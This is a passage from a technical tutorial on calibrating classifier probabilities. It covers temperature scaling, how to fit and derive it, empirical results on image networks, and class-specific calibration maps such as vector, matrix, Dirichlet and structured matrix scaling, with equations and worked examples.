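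Their other method, sorted cumulative isotonic regression (SCIR), avoids the division. It ranks the classes for each input and calibrates the running totals of their probabilities, which estimate the probability that the true class is the top one, among the top two, and so on. An output of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has running totals of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The corrected totals must rise with the original total and with the number of classes included. Subtracting each corrected total from the next gives the class probabilities, which sum to 1 because the last total is 1 by definition.

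The comparison covered 75 classifiers on seven collections of images and texts and ranked eight options for each, including no correction. On log loss, one-versus-rest isotonic regression had the worst average rank on five of the seven collections, behind even the uncorrected outputs, while NA-FIR had the best on five. The division is probably not the only cause, since isotonic fits on sparse data also produce zero probabilities, which log loss penalizes heavily. On class-wise ECE, one-versus-rest isotonic regression did much better and ranked first on a collection of newsgroup posts. SCIR often had the lowest top-class ECE but did worse on log loss, which Arad and Rosset attribute to near-zero differences between its running totals. Both new methods are slow for calibration maps. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, NA-FIR took about 15 minutes and SCIR about two hours, while temperature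 scaling took seconds.

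## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes only seconds because it fits a single number, however many classes there are. It divides every logit by a temperature $T > 0$ before the softmax:

$$g(z) = \text{softmax}(z/T), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give these probabilities at four temperatures:

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
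| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.415 | 0.307 | 0.278 |

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence, and lower temperatures move them towards 0 or 1, which corrects underconfidence. The softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1 at every temperature, so temperature scaling doesn't need the renormalization step that distorts one-versus-rest corrections.

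Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result. In the example, increasing $T$ from 1 to 2 reduces the ratio of class 1's probability to class 2's from 20 to its square root, about 4.5.

The name comes from statistical physics, where this formula gives the probability that a system at temperature $T$ is in a state with energy $-z_k$. Guo and colleagues, who popularized the method, knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace this use to a 1958 paper by the statistician D. R. Cox, who used the two-class version to test whether forecasts were calibrated. A best-fitting temperature of 1 suggested that they were, and a higher one meant that they varied too much.

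### Fitting the temperature

The fit minimizes log loss on the calibration set. The mathematics is simpler in terms of $\beta = 1/T$. For an example with logits $z$ and true class $y$, the loss and its first two derivatives are

$$\ell(\beta) = \log \sum_k e^{\beta z_k} - \beta z_y, \qquad \ell'(\beta) = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y, \qquad \ell''(\beta) = \sum_k p_k z_k^2 - \Bigl(\sum_k p_k z_k\Bigr)^2.$$

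The second derivative is the variance of the logit of a class drawn at random with probabilities $p_k$. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$, and so is its average over the calibration set. The lowest point is where the first derivatives average to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

At the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the model. An overconfident network's expected logit is too high at $T = 1$, and raising the temperature lowers it.

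Suppose ten calibration examples all have logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the true class is class 1 for seven of them, class 2 for two and class 3 for one. The average true-class logit is (7 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/10 = 3.0. The expected logit is 3.79 at $T = 1$ and 3.11 at $T = 2$, and it reaches 3.0 at about $T = 2.2$. At that temperature, the predicted probabilities are 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11, and the log loss is 0.80, down from 1.07 at $T = 1$. The probabilities are close to the true frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but don't match them exactly, because adjusting the single parameter $T$ only guarantees a match to the average logit.

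The balance condition can also be stated in terms of entropy. At the best temperature, the actual log loss equals the average entropy of the predictions. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is the log loss it would have on average if its probabilities were true. Mattei and Loureiro point out that one could match some other quantity instead, and they describe expectation consistency, which chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy.

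Most existing software searches over $T$, although the loss is not convex in $T$. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, search over $\beta = 1/T$ instead. The slope of the loss only rises as $\beta$ increases, so they use bisection to find where it crosses zero. Their implementation ran faster than four existing ones and gave an equal or lower test loss.

The fit fails if the network labels every calibration example correctly. As with Platt scaling on perfectly separated classes, the loss then keeps falling as $\beta$ increases, and the best temperature is zero. A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of making no errors on 50 examples, and the fit would then give every prediction a probability of 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \ge 1$, so that the map can never add confidence, or smoothing the labels slightly,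 much as Platt did with his targets.

### The maximum-entropy derivation

Guo and colleagues also derived temperature scaling without assuming a softmax. Let $q_{ik}$ be the corrected probability of class $k$ for example $i$, free to take any value between 0 and 1. The derivation looks for the values with the highest total entropy, $-\sum_i\sum_k q_{ik}\log q_{ik}$, under two conditions. The probabilities for each example must sum to 1, and they must satisfy the balance condition:

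$$\sum_i \sum_k q_{ik}\, z_{ik} = \sum_i z_{i,y_i}.$$

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each condition, here $\lambda$ to the balance condition and $\mu_i$ to the sum for example $i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_{ik}$ to zero gives

$$-\log q_{ik} - 1 + \lambda z_{ik} + \mu_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_{ik} = e^{\lambda z_{ik}}\, e^{\mu_i - 1}.$$

The second factor is the same for every class, so it only makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is $\text{softmax}(\lambda z_i)$, which is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\lambda$. All examples share one temperature because a single balance condition covers them all. Also requiring the corrected probabilities for each class to add up to the number of examples in that class would add a logit shift for each class.

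Temperature scaling therefore gives the highest-entropy predictions that satisfy the balance condition on the average logit. It can still make predictions more certain. If the network is underconfident, the balance condition requires $\lambda$ to be above 1, which lowers the entropy. The derivation does not show that the corrected probabilities are true, because the real class frequencies may be less spread out than a constraint on one average allows.

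Mattei and Loureiro give a related result for a single input. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to the network's output is a temperature-scaled version of that output. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For example, the closest distribution to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) with an entropy of 0.9 is about (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), which corresponds to a temperature of 2.7.

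### What the temperature preserves

Dividing an input's logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so every input keeps its predicted label and accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear map of the logits preserves the predicted label for all possible inputs, apart from maps that also add the same amount to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. A more flexible map must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing some labels.

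With two classes, the order of the inputs by confidence also stays the same, because confidence depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits, and temperature scaling divides every difference by the same number. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) concludes that when a network sorts pixels into two classes and passes the most uncertain ones to a person, selecting them by rank gives the same pixels at any temperature.

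With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs ranked by confidence. Suppose a classifier has four classes. On input A, one logit is 1 below the top logit and the other two are 20 below it. On input B, all three are 2.5 below.

| | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input A, gaps of 1, 20 and 20 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Input B, gaps of 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

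Before scaling, the classifier is more confident on input B than on input A. At $T = 4$ the order is reversed, because all three competing classes on B have gained probability, while two of those on A still have very little. A hospital that refers its least confident cases to a doctor would refer A before scaling and B afterwards.

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, in trained networks, softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a competing score did, and that temperature scaling removed 66 per cent of that lead. This kind of separation depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so temperature scaling must have changed their order.

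Temperature scaling can also change the average probability of each class. Suppose a two-class network gives the positive class a probability of 0.97 on 30 per cent of inputs and 0.30 on the rest, which averages 50 per cent. At $T = 2$ these become 0.85 and 0.40, and the average rises to 53 per cent. If half the inputs are positive, the scaling has introduced an error in the predicted share of positives that a temperature alone cannot remove.

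### A case that one number cannot fix

Two-class temperature scaling is Platt scaling on the logit with $a = 1/T$ and no shift. Without the shift, it cannot calibrate both groups of inputs in the following example. Half the inputs have a logit of 3 and are positive 80 per cent of the time, although the network gives them a probability of 0.953. The other half have a logit of 1 and are positive 73.1 per cent of the time, as the network predicts.

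| | Logit 3 | Logit 1 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.80 | 0.73 | |
| Network's probability | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.615 |
| Temperature scaling, $T = 1.86$ | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.555 |
| Platt scaling, $a = 0.19$, $b = 0.81$ | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.541 |

The best temperature leaves the first group's confidence 0.033 too high and makes the second group's, which was already calibrated, 0.100 too low. These errors satisfy the balance condition, which weights each error by its group's logit, because 3 × 0.033 = 1 × 0.100. The log loss still falls most of the way to its minimum, but the ECE improves only from 0.076 to 0.067.

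Platt scaling fits both groups exactly, but it moves the decision threshold, the logit at which the predicted probability is 0.5, from 0 to $-b/a$, or about −4.2. For a new input with a logit of −3, the probability of being positive would rise from 5 per cent to 56 per cent, changing its label. No calibration example has a logit near −3, so nothing in the data supports the change. Temperature scaling always keeps the threshold at 0, which protects accuracy when the network's labels are good but prevents a useful correction when the threshold is wrong.

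### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and data set. The image data sets included birds, cars, house numbers and the more general CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The text data sets contained news articles and film reviews. For each CIFAR data set, they trained the networks on 45,000 images, fitted the calibration maps on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. They measured top-class ECE with 15 bins.

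Their best-known result is for a ResNet with 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a technique that skips random layers during training. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 12.67 to 0.96 per cent and its log loss from 1.116 to 0.861. A selection of the other ECE results, in per cent, shows how much the benefit varied:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
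|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 12.67 | 0.96 | 2.46 | 4.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
| 20 News articles, averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Reuters articles, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the image tasks, but the CIFAR-10 and car results in this table contradict that. Temperature scaling did have a lower log loss than histogram binning, isotonic regression and the uncorrected network in all 19 cases. It also did not change the predicted labels, while one-versus-rest histogram binning raised the error rate of the CIFAR-100 network from 24.9 to 33.8 per cent.

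A more general map with a separate scale for each class performed about as well as temperature scaling, and its fitted scales were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional. Mattei and Loureiro still consider it an open question why such a simple map works so well, because the ideal correction is nonlinear even in very simple cases.

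### Why the networks were overconfident

Small networks from earlier decades were fairly well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of LeNet, an older five-layer network, was close to its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer ResNet was far above its accuracy. To look for causes of this overconfidence, they varied one feature of a network at a time.

Guo and colleagues found that expected calibration error grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, to a six-layer network, even though accuracy improved slightly. Designers had been using less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving with more weight decay well past the point where accuracy was best. Guo and colleagues say they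 cannot claim these features cause miscalibration.

They attribute this to the networks overfitting the log loss without overfitting the labels. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the test log loss rose. The network was learning to choose better labels, but its confidence kept rising, as described in the first section, which made its probabilities worse. The best temperature rose throughout training as the entropy of the predictions fell.

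This account does not require a deep network. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, cite earlier proofs that ordinary logistic regression, which has a single layer, is badly miscalibrated when the number of features is comparable to the number of training examples. However, Mattei and Loureiro cite studies of such models in which calibration worsens and then improves as the number of parameters grows.

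### Newer networks

By 2021, four years after Guo and colleagues' paper, the link between accuracy and overconfidence had weakened. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 40,000. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, even before any correction. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which, unlike ResNets, don't rely on convolution (sliding small filters across an image).

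Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE, but they also made fewer errors. Size could not explain the differences between families, and neither did the amount of pretraining data. After temperature scaling, a ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 on 12.8 million and 0.0185 on 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main cause, although they did not isolate which part of it matters.

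They also used temperature scaling as a diagnostic. A temperature removes the average overconfidence or underconfidence, so any remaining error must have another source. Several model families whose calibration overlapped before scaling were clearly separated afterwards, and the newest architectures were still the best calibrated.

One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident and needed a temperature below 1. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower value and spreads the difference over the other classes. Minderer and colleagues trained further networks with different amounts of smoothing and found that some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but training without it gave the lowest ECE afterwards. They therefore recommend training without label smoothing and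 fitting a temperature.

Underconfidence has since become more common among image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found all of them underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly with an ECE of 0.038. This contradicts the trend towards better calibration that Minderer and colleagues had reported. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt had the lower ECE after correction. Hekler and colleagues mention newer regularization techniques among the differences between these models and older ones, and label smoothing may partly explain the underconfidence.

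The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) accordingly warns against assuming that overconfidence is the main failure. It is still common in language models, though. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that these models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining and lose some of that calibration through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a best temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.71. The study chose the temperature that minimized ECE, which need not be the one that minimizes log loss. (The temperature that users set when generating text is a different matter, since nobody fits it to labelled data.)

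### What determines the best temperature

The best temperature has an exact formula in a simple model that Berta and colleagues analysed. Two equally common classes have Gaussian features with the same covariance and opposite means, and a linear classifier produces the score. The scores are then Gaussian too, with means $m$ and $-m$ and a common variance $v$. The formula for Platt scaling in the previous section gives $a = 2m/v$ and $b = 0$, so

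$$T = \frac{v}{2m} = \frac{\sqrt{v}}{2m/\sqrt{v}}.$$

Berta and colleagues call the numerator the confidence level and the denominator the expertise level. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by 2 doubles the confidence level but doesn't change the expertise level, which depends only on how well the scores separate the classes. A classifier with a 10 per cent error rate has an expertise level of 2.56. It is calibrated if the standard deviation of its scores within each class is also 2.56, and it needs a temperature of 2 if the standard deviation is 5.13.

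Temperature scaling removes all the calibration error in this model. If one class is more common or the means are not opposite, the correction also needs a shift, as in the two-group example.

Li and Sur reach a similar formula from a different starting point. In their model, the features are Gaussian over all inputs, and the chance of a positive depends on a true set of weights, scaled so that the true scores have variance 1. Training finds other weights, at an angle $\theta$ to the true ones, whose scores have standard deviation $r$. The best temperature is approximately

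$$T = \frac{r\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\sin^2\theta}}{\cos\theta}.$$

The formula is exact if the true probabilities follow a rescaled Gaussian cumulative curve, which closely resembles the sigmoid. With $r = 1$, the temperature is 1 when the two sets of weights point the same way, 1.2 when the angle between them is 30 degrees, and 2.3 when it is 60 degrees. The part of the true score that the learned weights miss acts as noise, so the more they miss, the lower the confidence should be. Platt scaling converges to this correction as the calibration set grows, and no other function of the learned score has a lower expected log loss.

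Both formulas concern linear classifiers with Gaussian features, so they do not predict the temperature of a deep network. But they explain how two networks with the same accuracy can need very different temperatures. Accuracy depends on the direction of the weights, while confidence also depends on their length.

### Training for calibration directly

If the best temperature reflects the scale of the logits, one might control that scale during training. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) does this through the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the logits can change for a given change in the input. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides this constant by $T$. After each pass through the training data, the method fits a temperature on a calibration set and divides the permitted constant by it. This tightens the limit when the network is overconfident and loosens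 it when the network is underconfident. From four different starting values, the constant settled at the same level, where the best temperature is 1. The method then adds the calibration data to the training set for a final round of training.

Chiron and colleagues' experiments also show that calibration depends on more than the scale of the logits. A network trained with a limit of 1 needed its logits multiplied by about 1.85 to be calibrated. If only scale mattered, a network trained with a limit of 1.85 would have been calibrated, but the limit that worked was about 32. They attribute most of the difference to accuracy, since the tightly limited network learned much less about the images.

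In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the temperature together with the network, on the same data and loss, but let it change more slowly than the other parameters. Their method needs no calibration set. On three image datasets, jointly trained versions of several calibration maps generally matched or beat their post-hoc counterparts in accuracy, log loss and Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), though most differences were within the variation between runs. Slowing the learning of the network's last layer, with no added map, worked equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the different learning speeds than from the temperature itself.

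Berta and colleagues argue that training should aim for low refinement error and leave calibration error to the temperature. The expected log loss is the sum of these two errors, and refinement error is the part that would remain after perfect calibration because the outputs do not fully separate the classes. Temperature scaling does not affect refinement error, since anyone who knows $T$ can recover the original probabilities from the scaled ones. In support, they cite a 2021 finding that changing the training loss improved calibration before post-hoc correction but not after it.

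In practice, they fit a temperature after every pass through the training data and keep the version of the network with the lowest validation loss after scaling. The usual rule uses the loss before scaling, which can reject a network that separates the classes better but is temporarily overconfident. They compared the two rules on image networks, trained ten times on each of three data sets, and on 196 tabular data sets. With a temperature fitted at the end in both cases, their rule gave a lower test loss on the image data sets and on most of the tabular data sets with at least 10,000 rows. The results for smaller tabular data sets were too noisy to show which rule was better.

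## Class-specific scales, shifts and matrices

A single temperature cannot correct a network that gives one class too much probability and another too little. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. After temperature scaling, its top-class confidence passed a statistical test for calibration at the 1 per cent level. But the predicted probabilities for one class differed from the observed frequencies in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class differed in the opposite direction.

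Most maps that treat the classes differently have the form

$$g(z) = \text{softmax}(Wz + b),$$

where $W$ is a square matrix of weights and $b$ holds one shift per class. The new logit of class $k$ is $w_{k1}z_1 + \dots + w_{kK}z_K + b_k$. The maps differ in which of these numbers the fit may change:

| Map | What the fit can change | Parameters | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
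| Temperature scaling | One scale for all classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift-only map | A shift per class | $K$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Vector scaling | A scale and a shift per class | $2K$ | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | Every weight and a shift per class | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 1,001,000 |

### The shift-only map

The shift-only map adds a constant $c_k$ to the logit of class $k$ for every input. Since $e^{z_k + c_k} = e^{z_k}e^{c_k}$, this multiplies each probability by $e^{c_k}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

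$$p_k(c) = \frac{e^{z_k + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c_j}} = \frac{p_k\, e^{c_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{c_j}}.$$

If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adding $\ln 2$ to the second logit doubles the second value to 0.6 before normalization. Dividing by the new total of 1.3 gives about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, so the predicted class changes from class 1 to class 2. The ratio between classes 1 and 3 is still 2.5. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only $K - 1$ of the $K$ shifts are independent.

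A shift has the same effect as a change in the assumed class frequencies. Suppose a network gives correct probabilities where three classes are equally common, and someone then uses it where class 2 makes up half of all inputs and the others a quarter each. If the inputs within each class look the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of class $k$ by its new frequency divided by its old one, and rescales. The factors are 1.5 for class 2 and 0.75 for the others. Since the factor for class 2 is twice as large, the correct update is the shift of $\ln 2$ in the example above. In general, if the frequencies change from $\pi_k$ to $\pi'_k$, the shifts are

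$$c_k = \log\frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}.$$

Conversely, any set of shifts corresponds to new frequencies proportional to $\pi_k e^{c_k}$. But a fitted shift is not necessarily evidence of a real change in frequency, because a network can need a shift even when the class frequencies have stayed the same. Berta and colleagues derive the ideal correction for classes whose logits are Gaussian. In this correction, the shift for each class contains the logarithm of its frequency plus terms that depend on the mean and spread of its logits.

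To fit the shifts, we maximize the log-likelihood of the calibration labels:

$$\ell(c) = \sum_i \Bigl[z_{i,y_i} + c_{y_i} - \log \sum_j e^{z_{ij} + c_j}\Bigr].$$

The shift $c_k$ appears in the middle term once for each example of class $k$, so that term contributes the number of such examples, $N_k$, to the derivative. The derivative of the last term is the predicted probability of class $k$. Setting the total to zero gives

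$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c_k} = N_k - \sum_i p_{ik}(c) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_i p_{ik}(c) = N_k.$$

At the best fit, the predicted probabilities for each class add up to the number of examples of that class. For example, suppose a network gives probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to 130 calibration examples and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to another 120:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
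| Sum of the network's probabilities | 89 | 63 | 98 |
| Calibration examples of the class | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| Sum after raising the second logit by $\ln 2$ | 70 | 100 | 80 |

The single shift of $\ln 2$ makes all three sums match, so it is the best fit. The labels affect this fit only through the three class counts. If all 100 members of class 2 were among the first 130 examples, the fitted shift would be the same, but the probabilities would be wrong for both groups. The map therefore guarantees only that the average probability for each class is right on the calibration set.

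Temperature scaling introduced this error in an earlier two-class example, where a temperature of 2 raised the average probability of the positive class from 50 to 53 per cent. Lowering the positive logit by 0.16 after the scaling brings the average back to 50 per cent.

Hofman and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is concave in the shifts. If the shifts move in a direction $d$, the second derivative is

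$$-\sum_i \text{Var}_{k \sim p_i}(d_k),$$

where the variance is over a class $k$ drawn with the probabilities predicted for example $i$. This is negative unless all the shifts move by the same amount, which has no effect. The best-fitting shifts are therefore unique up to an added constant, and a simple search will find them.

The fit has a finite solution as long as every class appears in the calibration set. This is true even if the network labels every example correctly, when the best temperature is zero. If a class has no examples, its predicted probabilities would have to add up to zero, so its shift falls without limit.

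Many networks already contain such shifts, because their last layer adds a trainable constant, called a bias, to each logit. If training reaches the minimum of the plain log loss, the fitting condition holds on the training set, and no further shifts can reduce the loss there. Decalibration uses the shift-only map to measure how far the shifts can move from the best fit before the result becomes implausible given the data.

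### Vector scaling

Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced, gives each class its own scale as well as a shift:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j z_j + b_j}}.$$

The fit must satisfy the count condition for the shifts and one further condition for each scale:

$$\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} z_{ik} = \sum_i p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

Temperature scaling only requires these sums to match when added over all classes, so an error in one class can offset an error in another, whereas vector scaling requires them to match for each class. With two classes and log-probabilities as input, vector scaling is the same map as beta calibration, except that beta calibration doesn't allow negative slopes.

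Using different scales for different classes also makes the result depend on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect softmax alone. Suppose vector scaling multiplies the second logit by 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.68, 0.23 and 0.09, but logits of 12, 11 and 10 give 0.80, 0.10 and 0.11, even though both sets give the same probabilities before scaling. Using log-probabilities as input avoids this because they are the same for both sets. As noted earlier, Berta and colleagues found no significant loss from using them.

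### Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Vector scaling uses only the diagonal of $W$. Matrix scaling, also from Guo and colleagues, fits the off-diagonal weights too, so the logit of one class can affect the new logit of another. Silva Filho and colleagues compare it to an extra fully connected layer.

Suppose a map takes log-probabilities as input and changes nothing except through an off-diagonal weight of 0.5 from class 1 to class 2. This weight multiplies the probability of class 2 by the square root of the probability of class 1, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. An output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.64, 0.25, 0.11), while (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) becomes (0.13, 0.12, 0.75). Class 2 starts at 0.3 in both cases but falls much further when the probability of class 1 is low. This correction makes sense if class 2 is often confused with class 1 but not with class 3.

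Kull and colleagues fitted a calibration map to a network that reads house numbers. One of the map's largest off-diagonal weights raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave 8 a high probability. The map reduced the number of 2s misclassified as 8s by 26.

Their map, Dirichlet calibration, applies matrix scaling to log-probabilities. It comes from an assumption about how the network's outputs vary within each class. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution from a single probability to a whole vector $q$, with a density proportional to $\prod_k q_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. Suppose that the outputs for inputs of class $j$ follow a Dirichlet distribution with its own parameters $\alpha^{(j)}$, and that class $j$ has overall frequency $\pi_j$. Bayes' rule then gives

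$$\log P(Y = j \mid q) = \sum_k \bigl(\alpha^{(j)}_k - 1\bigr)\log q_k + \log \pi_j - \log B\bigl(\alpha^{(j)}\bigr) + \text{const},$$

where $B(\alpha^{(j)})$ is the number that makes the density integrate to 1, and the constant is the same for every class. This is $\text{softmax}(W \log q + b)$ with weights $w_{jk} = \alpha^{(j)}_k - 1$ and shifts $b_j = \log \pi_j - \log B(\alpha^{(j)})$. The class frequency again enters through the shift. With two classes, the map reduces to beta calibration.

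The map is right whenever the log ratio of any two class densities is linear in the log-probabilities. The outputs need not follow Dirichlet distributions, just as Platt scaling does not require Gaussian scores.

The number of parameters is a bigger problem than the assumption. By a standard large-sample approximation, each free parameter raises the expected log loss on new data by about $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. With 10 classes and 5,000 examples, matrix scaling adds about 0.01. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, about two per example, and the approximation gives an increase of about 1. The approximation is no longer accurate there, but an increase that large would nearly equal the log loss of the uncorrected CIFAR-100 network in the previous section. Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling made networks with around a hundred or more classes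 worse, and concluded that any map with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularization.

Kull and colleagues disagreed, and proposed a penalty on some of the parameters. Their fit minimizes

$$\text{log loss} + \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j \ne k} w_{jk}^2 + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_j b_j^2.$$

The penalty applies to the off-diagonal weights and the shifts (intercepts), but not to the diagonal weights, which can freely follow the biases of individual classes. The off-diagonal weights and the shifts have separate penalty strengths, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, because the weights multiply logits while the shifts are added to them. Kull and colleagues choose both strengths by cross-validation on the calibration set.

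To check whether the remaining off-diagonal weights mattered, they also fitted matrix scaling with this penalty to 14 image networks and then set those weights to zero without refitting. On six networks the log loss barely changed, so the penalty had already effectively removed the weights. On the other eight the loss rose significantly. This test exaggerates the weights' importance because the diagonal cannot adjust, but on these eight networks the full map also beat a separately fitted vector scaling.

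### Structured matrix scaling

Kull and colleagues' penalty divides the sum of squared weights by the number of weights, so each weight faces a weaker penalty as the number of classes grows. That is the opposite of what the risk of overfitting calls for. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues introduced, reverses this. It begins with temperature scaling and then applies

$$W = I + \text{diag}(v) + M,$$

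where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts the scale of each class, and $M$ contains only off-diagonal weights. With the shifts $b$, this makes $K(K+1)$ parameters, the same number as in matrix scaling. The default fit minimizes

$$\text{log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\|b\|^2 + \frac{K}{n}\|v\|^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squares. If $b$, $v$ and $M$ are all zero, the result is plain temperature scaling, and if only $M$ is zero, it is vector scaling. The penalties therefore pull the map towards simpler ones, and the off-diagonal weights, which are the most numerous, face the strongest pull:

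| Classes | Calibration examples | Penalty on scales and shifts | Penalty on off-diagonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |

A simplified calculation for one off-diagonal weight shows what these numbers do. Near its minimum, the average log loss is roughly quadratic in the weight, say $\frac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best value without a penalty. Adding a penalty $s w^2$ moves the best value to

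$$w = \frac{h}{h + 2s}\, w^*.$$

Let $h = 0.1$ and $w^* = 0.2$. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the weight shrinks to 0.005, and the map is close to vector scaling. With 500,000 examples, the weight is 0.14, so the map keeps most of the correction. The penalty shrinks real effects and random errors in $w^*$ by the same factor. But it is strong only when there are few examples per parameter, which is when random errors are largest.

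For comparison, Berta and colleagues ran Dirichlet calibration with its recommended default of $\lambda = 0.001$. With 100 classes, the penalty coefficient on each squared off-diagonal weight is then only about $10^{-7}$, whatever the number of examples. Cross-validation can find a larger $\lambda$, but doing so requires many more fits.

Temperature scaling comes first because the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the logits. If one network's logits are ten times as large as another's, a weight one tenth as large produces the same change but incurs only a hundredth of the penalty. Without a common scale, the penalty would regularize confident networks less.

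The default strengths come from setting every constant and exponent in a more general penalty to 1. Berta and colleagues also tuned these values on 33 tabular data sets, which improved results on those data sets but not on 32 others, so they kept the defaults. Tuning also favoured penalties that grow with the number of parameters in a group, contrary to Kull and colleagues' design. In the later *CalArena* benchmark, structured matrix scaling ranked first on average among multiclass methods, while plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling.

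Penalties do not reduce the computation needed to fit the weights. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, fitting about a million of them was too slow, so Berta and colleagues used a version without $M$, called structured vector scaling. They also left out the multiclass counterpart of quadratic scaling, although their theory supports it. That map includes products of logits, so it has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or 1,110 for 10 classes and about a billion for 1,000.

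### Maps that keep the order of classes

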